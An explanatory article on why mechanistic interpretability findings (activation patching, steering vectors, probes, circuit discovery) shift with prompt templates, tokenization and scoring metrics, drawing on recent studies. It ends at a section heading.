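# Why interpretability results change with the prompt format, and how shared tokens make patching and steering experiments comparable

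## Prompts, activations and patching: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's output by examining and altering the numbers, called activations, that the network computes to produce it. With large language models, researchers mostly run a chosen prompt and then read, copy or add to the activations. The findings often change when a researcher rewords the task, wraps it in a chat model's markup or asks for a different form of answer. For example, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different wordings of one task activate different parts of the same model. One partial remedy is to keep certain tokens identical in all the prompts of an experiment, so that researchers can intervene at the same place in each. Individual studies each use part of this practice, but no published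 standard for it appears to exist.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the pieces that a language model works on. A common word is often one token, while a rarer word is often several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Other models split the word differently.

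At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Layers add to the stream through attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

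In attention, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction that much of the later argument relies on. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore have identical activations before the first token that differs, and only the last position of a prompt can draw on all of it. An activation also reflects the tokens before it, so the same question mark can have different activations at the end of a bare question and at the end of a question preceded by chat markup.

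### What a prompt format consists of

The prompt format is the way a researcher presents a task to the model. Its main part is the prompt template, which is fixed wording with slots that change from example to example, such as "The capital of [country] is". For chat models, the format also includes the chat template, the special tokens and role labels that the developer wraps around each message. The form of the answer is part of the format too, and may be one word that completes a sentence, a full sentence, or a letter from a multiple-choice list.

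These can greatly change the answer even to a harmless question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of model training, gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A base model, trained only to continue text, might go on with "What is the capital of Germany?", while a model with instruction training would reply "The capital of France is Paris." An unfinished sentence is a better way to get the answer from a base model. The chat column below follows the layout of ChatML, an early message format from OpenAI.

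| | Plain completion | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wording | a start-of-sequence marker | a start-of-sequence marker, a marker that opens a message, the label "user", a line break |
| Wording | The capital of France is | What is the capital of France? |
| After the wording | nothing | a marker that closes the message, a line break, another opening marker, the label "assistant", a line break |
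| Likely answer | Paris | The capital of France is Paris. |

Other developers use other markers; the wrapper of the Zephyr models, for instance, has a separate marker for each role. In the plain version, the last position before the answer holds the word "is", and the next token is "Paris". In the chat version, that position holds a line break, and the next token is "The". A researcher who looks up the logit of "Paris" at the last prompt position therefore measures the model's answer in the plain version but largely misses it in the chat version.

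The form of the answer can also change while the question stays the same. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested behaviours with two-option questions, measuring the probability of the letter A or B. They then removed the options from most of the same questions and had GPT-4 rate the free-text replies from 1 to 10.

### Activation patching, step by step

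Activation patching tests whether an activation matters by copying it from one run of the model into another and measuring the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two unfinished sentences, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, where "corrupted" means only that the prompt leads to a different answer.

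1. **Source run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations.
2. **Target run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output, which favours "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** The model runs on the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, at one layer and one position, with its saved counterpart. The model computes everything downstream afresh.
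4. **Readout.** The researcher compares the patched output with that of the target run. A shift towards "Paris" means that the copied activation was enough to carry at least some of the difference between the two landmarks.

Researchers learn little from a single patch, so they repeat the procedure over many layers and positions. They may copy the whole residual stream at a position or only the output of one head or MLP. Patching at "The" changes nothing, because both sentences start with it. Patching the whole stream at the last position after the final layer always yields "Paris", because only the conversion into logits remains. The patches between these two extremes are informative because their results aren't known in advance. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, with the target sentence extended to "The Colosseum is in the city of", copying the layer-20 vector from "Tower" was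 enough to change the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

Step 3 requires each position in the source prompt to have a counterpart in the target prompt. The position map is the rule that pairs them. If both prompts have the same number of tokens and the same structure, the map is trivial. Zhang and Nanda therefore built their set of 145 factual prompt pairs so that both prompts in each pair had the same length under GPT-2's tokenizer.

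The procedure above, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, is called denoising. The reverse, noising, inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two are not symmetric, since denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose a component C fires only if A and B both fire. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C, because when either A or B is corrupted, the other still makes C fire.

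### The logit difference and the recovery score

To put a number on the readout, researchers commonly subtract the logit of the wrong answer from the logit of the right one. In the example,

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome").

The recovery score then expresses the patched result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

R = (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt).

If LD is 6 on the Eiffel sentence, −4 on the Colosseum sentence and 1 after the patch, then R = (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. R can fall outside that range, for instance when a patch pushes the output further towards "Rome". The formula also works for noising, but there an ineffective patch leaves R at 1 and a destructive one moves it towards 0. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large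 Language Model* (2026) applies this kind of normalised score to 160 prompt pairs across all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

Logits are preferable to probabilities here because the residual stream is a sum, so each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, while its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, also uses logits because they vary more smoothly and give a more stable score.

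The logit difference also has a weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that simply damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit, which raises the score. With the numbers above, a patch that left "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely would give LD = 0 and R = 0.4, even if it carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

### Steering vectors and probes

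Patching replaces an activation. Steering adds something to it. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that pushes the model towards a behaviour, and a common way to find one is to subtract two averages:

v = mean activation on prompts with the behaviour − mean activation on prompts without it.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference in means as a widely used estimator, computed for each layer and token position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that when the prompts come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. While the model generates text, the researcher adds αv to the residual stream, where α sets the strength and sign of the steering.

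Panickssery and colleagues built their pairs from multiple-choice questions, identical except for the answer letter at the end, and read the activations at that letter. They added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt. On 50 held-out questions about whether the model would accept being modified, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Other studies read activations at different positions. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), for example, takes them from chat-formatted prompts at the last token before the assistant's reply, a token that the chat template supplies.

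A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. A probe doesn't change the model's run, so a successful one shows only that the activations contain the information. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching or steering. Studies often combine probes with interventions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, takes its probe and its steering vector from the same position, where generation begins.

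### The indirect object task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on prompt formats comes from one small grammar exercise. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the 12-layer model GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates and used only single-token names, places and objects to keep positions aligned. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task. The two figures probably measure different things, because Wang and colleagues' comparison ignores every token except the two names.

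"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. Some of the heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this signal to direct attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces when researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing those activations with uninformative ones. Wang and colleagues used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. They had to average within each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. With the rest of the model ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which is 87% of the full model's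 performance. Wu and colleagues divide the change in output between corrupted and clean input in the circuit by the same change in the full model, so a perfect circuit scores 1.

Researchers can compare two circuits by counting the connections, or edges, they share. The Jaccard overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the circuits. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are shared.

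### Where current patching advice comes from

Zhang and Nanda made what they believed to be the first systematic study of how the details of patching affect its results, and found that they matter a good deal. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps the key token for a similar one, as with the two landmarks. The other adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. When they patched the MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

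The indirect object task suggests why. On clean sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" reverses the roles of the two names but leaves that pattern intact. Noise splits the attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, as if the mechanism had broken down. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers brings full recovery after a swap (1.04) but only partial recovery after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend swapping wherever the tokens allow it, because it keeps the model on the kind of text it normally handles.

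They also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than probability, which can miss heads in the circuit that work against the right answer. After a swap, the right name's probability was already only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability therefore missed one such head that the logit difference revealed. The results also depended on which token was corrupted. With the logit difference, changing the second "John" revealed one of the three name movers, while replacing the first two names with unrelated ones revealed all three. These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

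Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches of the residual stream, then moving on to single components, and computing several metrics side by side. Their central point is that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while using activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it processes the language. The result holds only for the distribution of prompts in the experiment, which includes the template, the chat wrapper and the form of the answer, even when the researcher never meant to study them.

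## What must match before two patching results can be compared

For two landmark sentences of equal length in one template, the position map is the identity, so position 3 maps to position 3. Between two templates, the researcher has to choose the map. A bad choice raises no error, because the software only copies one vector over another of the same size, and it returns a number whether or not the two positions correspond.

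The problem also arises without patching across formats. A researcher may run a separate experiment in each format, each with its own sound map, and report that the effect peaks "at the same position" in both. That claim also requires a map between the formats.

### Where the copied activation lands

Unequal length is the most obvious obstacle. If the source prompt has 12 tokens and the target has 15, the identity map leaves three target positions without a counterpart and matches the source's last position, from which the model predicts its answer, to the target's twelfth. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models still answer correctly when a prompt is damaged by deleting words, replacing words, shuffling the letters inside words or inserting irrelevant sentences. Because patching needs aligned tokens, they patched the pretrained models only on prompts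 with replaced words or shuffled letters. They found that the patches with the most influence shift from damaged positions in early layers to undamaged ones in later layers. For pretrained models, that finding does not cover insertion or deletion, and deletion was one of the two kinds of damage that hurt accuracy most.

Filler tokens can make the lengths equal, but they also change the prompt. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of models distilled from DeepSeek R1, pads each segment on the left. The padding can change the predicted answer, so the study discards samples whose logit difference exceeds 5 in absolute value after alignment.

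A single name can cause the same trouble inside one template. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can be one token where "Emilee" is two. In a short sentence, the positions then look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "Emily" | Emily | gave | a | drink | to | |
| With "Emilee" | Emi | lee | gave | a | drink | to |

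From position 2 onwards, pairing tokens by index is off by one, so the activation from "to" is patched into the position of "drink". An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2, so prompts that line up for one model may not line up for another.

Two prompts with the same number of tokens can still have different tokens at the same position. "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" both have five tokens if the tokenizer separates the "'s", but position 4 holds "France" in one and "city" in the other. A researcher could instead pair the two occurrences of "France", at positions 4 and 1, but their activations still aren't equivalent. The activation in the first prompt can carry information about the capital-of relation because "The capital of" comes before "France", whereas nothing comes before it in the second. A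 patch from the first prompt into the second may therefore work because of the country, the relation or both.

Prompts built from one template share an opening, so patching can skip many positions. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes patching that starts at the first token where two paired snippets differ, since no earlier activation can depend on the difference. Prompts from two different templates often differ from the first word, so they have no shared opening to skip.

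Finally, the same words may sit at different positions in the two prompts. A chat wrapper adds several tokens before a question, which moves every word in the question to a later position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the same word enters the residual stream as a different vector at position 4 than at position 12. Many newer models instead encode the distance between tokens inside attention, so shifting a whole question preserves the distances within it but changes its distance from the start of the prompt. The effect of the shift is hard to isolate because the added tokens also change the context.

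### What differs between the clean and corrupted prompts

Even when the positions correspond, two patching results may measure different effects if their corrupted prompts change different things. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

Two patching results are comparable only if the corrupted prompt changes the same thing in both experiments. In a multiple-choice question, it can change either the letter of the correct option or its content. Wong and colleagues used both kinds of change in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and their probes suggest that the model handles letter and content at different points. At the line break after the last option, a probe in the middle layers could read which option in the list had been selected. The letter became readable only later, near where the model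 gives its answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in order, probes at that line break could no longer predict the correct letter. Patching with a pair of prompts that differ only in their letters should therefore pick out later steps than patching with a pair that differ in content. The prompt "The capital of France is" has no answer letter, so a difference between its patching results and those of a multiple-choice version could come entirely from what the corrupted prompt changes.

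Within a single format, researchers can hold fixed the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes a fact or a rule but keeps the prompt's layout and length, so a change in output can be attributed to the altered information. The MIB benchmark goes further and fixes which corrupted input belongs to each original, so everyone who uses it tests the same contrast (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). To compare two formats, researchers have to make the same swap in both, such as France for Italy.

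### Answer tokens and their baselines

The readout can differ as well, since each format calls for its own answer tokens, and these have different probabilities before anyone patches anything.

If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in two formats, "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome" in both, but the difference in their probabilities depends on how much probability the two names hold together. That difference is 0.87 if they hold 90% in the plain completion, and 0.01 if they hold 1% in the chat version because most of the rest goes to "The". For prompts like these, *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports differences in both probability and logits. Probability alone could still miss components that work against the right answer.

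The choice of measure can change how an effect appears to be distributed across tokens. When Zhang and Nanda swapped landmarks or other subjects and patched MLPs, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Changing how answers are scored can fix part of the mismatch. In *What's in a Name?*, a study of how models interpret drug names, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the highest logit among several spellings of an answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", with and without a leading space. For answers of several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens instead of scoring only the first.

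### When the recovery score and the raw effect disagree

Normalising is supposed to take care of differences in scale. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* makes the case that it renders effects more comparable across questions and models. But the recovery score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and that gap changes with the format. Here are two invented formats, with logit differences in the first three rows:

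| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | +4 | +1 |
| Corrupted run | −4 | −1 |
| Patched run | 0 | +0.5 |
| Raw effect (patched − corrupted) | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gap (clean − corrupted) | 8 | 2 |
| Recovery score R | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The patch has a larger raw effect in format A and a higher recovery score in format B. Both calculations are correct, but the raw effect tends to be larger in any format where the model separates the two answers widely. The claim "this component matters more in format B" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher names the measure. Publishing the clean, corrupted and patched values lets readers calculate both measures.

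The result also depends on how the examples are averaged. The mean of the two recovery scores is 0.625, but dividing the total raw effect by the total gap gives 5.5/10, or 0.55. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) calculates the score for each example before averaging. The gaps in that paper are large, 10 to 13 logits on average, and it uses them as a scale for comparing sites, without assuming that a full effect equals 1.

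Errors distort R more when the gap between the clean and corrupted values is small. An error of 0.2 in the patched value changes R by 0.025 in format A and by 0.1 in format B. If the gap were only 0.2, the same error would look like full recovery. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) plots one of its controls in plain logit differences because the clean and corrupted values were nearly identical, which would have made percentages very unstable.

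In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with similarity scores for texts by the same author, so they counted how often the model ranked the right text above the wrong one after a patch. Small denominators don't affect this count, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the example above, format B would count as a success, but format A would not, because it ties at 0.

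### A false picture of specialisation by depth

In October 2026, a study showed how far the readout alone can mislead. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, asked whether early layers matter more for mathematics than for ordinary prose. They compared worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with encyclopedia articles from Wikitext, using 300 sequences of each. Their intervention wasn't patching from a clean run into a corrupted one. They disturbed either the first or the last third of the layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average at that position. Then they measured the damage D, the loss of accuracy in predicting the token three places past the visible text, and calculated

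I = [D early (maths) − D early (prose)] − [D late (maths) − D late (prose)].

A positive I looks like evidence that early layers specialise in mathematics. It was positive in all five models they audited. They then broke the result down by the type of token to be predicted in three of them:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace among targets, maths / prose | 8.1% / 2.5% | 9.5% / 2.8% | 8.2% / 2.7% |
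| I, all targets | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| I, whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| I, whitespace excluded | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The whole positive effect came from whitespace. In the maths solutions, the tokenizers often make the space before a number a separate token. Disturbing the late layers made a single space the top prediction at 70% to 91% of positions in these texts, whatever the right token was, so accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The late damage on whitespace was therefore negative, and subtracting it raised I.

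Repeating the experiment in more models did not prevent the problem, because the mix of tokens was repeated too. Li and colleagues also devised a screen that rates the risk of comparing two text collections. It uses only the tokenizer's output, mainly differences in the share of whitespace and in characters per token. Excluding whitespace reversed all 14 positive results among pairs rated medium or high risk, and 2 of 10 among the remaining pairs.

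Predicting three tokens ahead is unusual, and the whitespace effect was strongest in that setting. With ordinary next-token prediction and a different disturbance, content words showed a small positive effect, between 0.009 and 0.015 in five models. This effect arose because the undisturbed models already predicted more of the content words correctly in the maths texts, which left more correct predictions for the disturbance to disrupt. Matching the texts on this made the effect indistinguishable from zero.

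The target token may be a line break in one prompt format and a name in another, and a model may answer more accurately in one format than in the other. Li and colleagues recommend recording the target token next to each result and reporting effects by token type, which doesn't require running the model again.

### Keeping only pairs of equal length

Researchers usually handle misaligned positions by discarding every pair whose prompts differ in token length. Mo and colleagues did this in June 2026 when they tested whether a model recognises a drug name such as "ampicillin" as a whole word or relies on its ending ("-cillin" marks a class of antibiotics). For each of 653 drugs, they made ten sets of four names: the real one, one with an invented stem and the real ending (such as "dimicillin"), one with the real stem and an invented ending, and one with both parts invented.

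For patching, they kept only sets in which the four names had equal token counts, as did the four full prompts. They also required the real name to raise the probability of the expected answer by more than 0.1 over the fully invented one. The final dataset had 168 sets covering 56 endings. Because the token positions lined up, they could average the effects by layer and position. Restoring the real ending had a strong effect at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. Restoring the real stem had a much weaker effect.

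The 168 remaining sets are under 3% of the 6,530 candidates (ten for each of 653 drugs). Mo and colleagues don't report how many sets each requirement removed, so the loss can't be attributed to length matching alone. The probability requirement makes sense because a patch can't restore a difference that isn't there, but it favours drugs that the model already tells apart from nonsense. In the multiple-choice task, 384 of the 653 drugs failed a similar, stricter test in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. It is somewhat reassuring that, across three models and two tasks, reliance on the ending didn't correlate significantly with how the tokenizer split the name, but that check covered the models' answers, not the patching results.

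An experiment restricted to single-token names, as the indirect object task is, draws on a skewed sample. Nayeem and Rafiei examined nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register with 12 tokenizers. They found that 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Among the more common names, 49.8% of those associated with men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. The share was 47.2% for names associated with white people and 17.6% for names associated with Black people.

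The skew matters if models process single-token and multi-token names differently, and there is evidence that they do. An and Rudinger found that token length affected a BERT model's answers to questions about social situations, even among names associated with the same race and gender. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matched for frequency, length and demographic associations. In one of their four scenarios, about a fellowship applicant, they measured how strongly an intermediate layer favoured words such as "excellent". Averaged over three models, single-token names scored higher in all four scenarios, though the gap was clear in Qwen3-4B, small in Llama-3.1-8B and inconsistent in Ministral-3-3B. They don't claim that tokenization causes the gap, since the models may also have seen the names in different amounts of training text. Whatever the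 cause, a circuit found with single-token names may not carry over to multi-token names.

Length filtering also aligns prompts only within a format. A set of plain completions and a set of chat prompts can each pass the filter and still have no map between their token positions. If the researcher filters each set separately, different examples may remain, and they may cause an apparent difference between the formats. Keeping only the examples that pass in every format avoids this but shrinks the sample further. Researchers can instead keep prompts of unequal length and map their corresponding parts to each other, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* does for prompts whose amounts and dates take different numbers of tokens.

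## Whether a new template means a new circuit

Aligned positions, matched corrupted prompts and comparable answer tokens remove differences caused by the measurement. If two templates still give different patching results, the model may be computing its answer differently. Researchers usually check this by extracting a circuit from each template and counting the edges the circuits share. In 2026, several groups found that circuits for a single task can differ greatly between templates. Another group found circuits that shared fewer than half of their edges yet worked almost equally well on each other's prompts, so a low count doesn't establish that the model has two mechanisms.

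### How researchers extract a circuit

GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million, so patching each one separately takes a long time. Many studies instead estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one activation changed slightly. In EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a widely used method, the researcher moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and averages the gradient over the steps. Multiplying this average by the total change in the edge's activation gives the edge's score for that prompt. The researcher then averages the scores over all prompts, keeps the top-ranked edges as the circuit, ablates everything else and measures the circuit's faithfulness.

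A circuit can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the template. Wu and colleagues speak of resampling variance when new prompts from the same distribution yield a different circuit, and of rephrasing variance when reworded prompts do. They traced part of the resampling variance to the scoring. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if the activation barely moves during the steps in which the output is sensitive to it. Their replacement, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

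score of an edge = sum over all steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step).

To test this, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, but they still varied when the prompts were rephrased.

### Two groups of templates in GPT-2 small

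The clearest case is subject–verb agreement, in which the model must continue a sentence with a singular or plural verb. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in different templates. The circuits were large enough that their faithfulness differed from the ideal value of 1 by less than 0.2 on average. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Sampling noise can't explain the split, because it would have reduced the overlap within groups as well.

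The templates differ in grammar as well as wording, though. In "The [noun] from the [nouns]", the verb agrees with the first noun, so attention heads have to carry that noun's number past another noun to the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The [nouns] that the [noun]", the verb agrees with the last noun, whose number is already at that position. So although both templates test subject–verb agreement, it isn't surprising that they depend on different edges.

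Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on the indirect object task and on a task called greater-than, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. The circuits depended on the template in every combination of task and model. Some of this evidence is weaker. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, missed the faithfulness target. The only greater-than wording they list is "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", so the differences on that task may come more from changing the digits than from rewording.

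They also tried using one prompt's circuit on another prompt. They took the edges selected for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied them to "The teachers the parent". The activations still came from the teachers prompt and its corrupted version, and only the choice of edges changed. The measure was the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

| | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
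|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard overlap of 0.126, or about 164 shared edges. The teachers circuit still worked fairly well on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit left the wrong verb form more likely on the teachers prompt.

The example shows that the borrowed circuit failed to restore the right answer, but it doesn't quite establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the circuit pushed the output in the wrong direction. Every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation, and the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", requires the other verb form. The corrupted prompt's own score, which they don't give, may therefore be well below zero, and a circuit that did nothing would leave the output there.

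### Sparse models don't merge the circuits

If a model uses several circuits for one task, training it with fewer connections might force it to reuse a single circuit. Wu and colleagues tested this on sparse models, in which most weights are zero. The models came from a research group that had found smaller circuits in them. They write Python code, so the tasks were closing a string with the matching quotation mark and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif".

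Each circuit contained about 5.2% of all edges. In the dense and sparse models with the closest test loss, the average overlap between circuits from different templates was 0.369 (dense) and 0.312 (sparse) on the quotation task, and 0.393 and 0.392 on the "else" task. The sparse model's circuits therefore overlapped no more than the dense model's. Among the sparse models, overlap on the quotation task rose from 0.306 to 0.342 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may simply have had fewer components available and used each for more purposes.

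None of these models has the near-zero overlap found in GPT-2 small. Two random selections of 5.2% of the edges would overlap by only about 0.03, so the templates' circuits have a good deal in common in these models.

Wu and colleagues argue that because the number of possible templates is unlimited, a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and nobody can be sure what an intervention on a known circuit will do under a new wording. They suggest using the overlap between template circuits as a rough guide to how far to trust such an intervention. That advice depends on the assumption that circuits with different edges work differently.

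### Families of prompts

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result without patching or this kind of gradient. They built 3,000 prompts for the indirect object task, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). John was the giver in both orders.

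The ACC++ method traces a circuit backwards from a single run. It starts with the components that raise the logit of the correct name. For each attention head among them, it removes incoming signals one at a time, strongest first, until the head's attention to the relevant token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and ACC++ then moves on to the components that wrote them. A signal is a direction in the residual stream, so two circuits can share an edge but carry different signals along it.

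Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt that each model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, the circuits differed mainly by surface wording and hardly at all by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated only weakly by name order, and two circuits from the same template were barely more alike than two from the whole dataset. Researchers therefore can't assume that a change of wording that has little effect on the circuit in one model will have little effect in another.

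Franco and colleagues represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in it. When they compared these representatives, they found that some signals recurred across families and that different heads sometimes played similar roles. The families were most distinct when the comparison between circuits included signals, and less distinct when it included only edges or only components.

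The number of families also depends on how similar a researcher requires their members to be. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2b with a fixed prompt format, varying only the number of digits in each operand from one to eight, which gave 64 subtasks. Sun scored the importance of every edge for each subtask, rather than selecting a set of edges, and measured how well the rankings correlated between subtasks. Requiring a correlation of 0.6 produced about five families, including one for operands of equal length. At 0.4 there was one family, and as the threshold approached 1 the number approached 64. Whether the model has one circuit for addition or five therefore depends on the threshold. The families do reflect differences in the model's behaviour. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family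 from those with the longer number second, and accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders.

### How one faithful circuit can join two mechanisms

If templates really do use different mechanisms, a circuit extracted from a mixture of templates might be expected to fail the faithfulness check. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that it can pass easily. They deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks. Half of the prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =". The other half tested entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They extracted circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges:

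| Prompts used to extract the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, yet the mixed circuit does well on both.

This happens because the scores are averaged across prompts. Suppose edge A has a score of 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity prompt, edge B has the opposite scores, and edge C has 0.1 on all prompts. In the mixed dataset, A and B both average 0.4 and C averages 0.1, so A and B enter the circuit together, even though B contributes little on an addition prompt. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit contains enough for each prompt and doesn't penalize parts that the prompt doesn't need.

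The real mixed circuit fits this account. Of its edges, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity circuit and 2% in neither. Across all the task pairs, models and scoring methods that Rai and colleagues tested, 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one single-task circuit.

A dataset built from many templates can hide a difference between them in the same way. Researchers often use several templates so that their results won't depend on one wording, then report a single faithfulness score averaged over the whole set. A high score could come from one mechanism that works for every template, or from several mechanisms that each work for different templates.

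### Testing a circuit on another variant of the task

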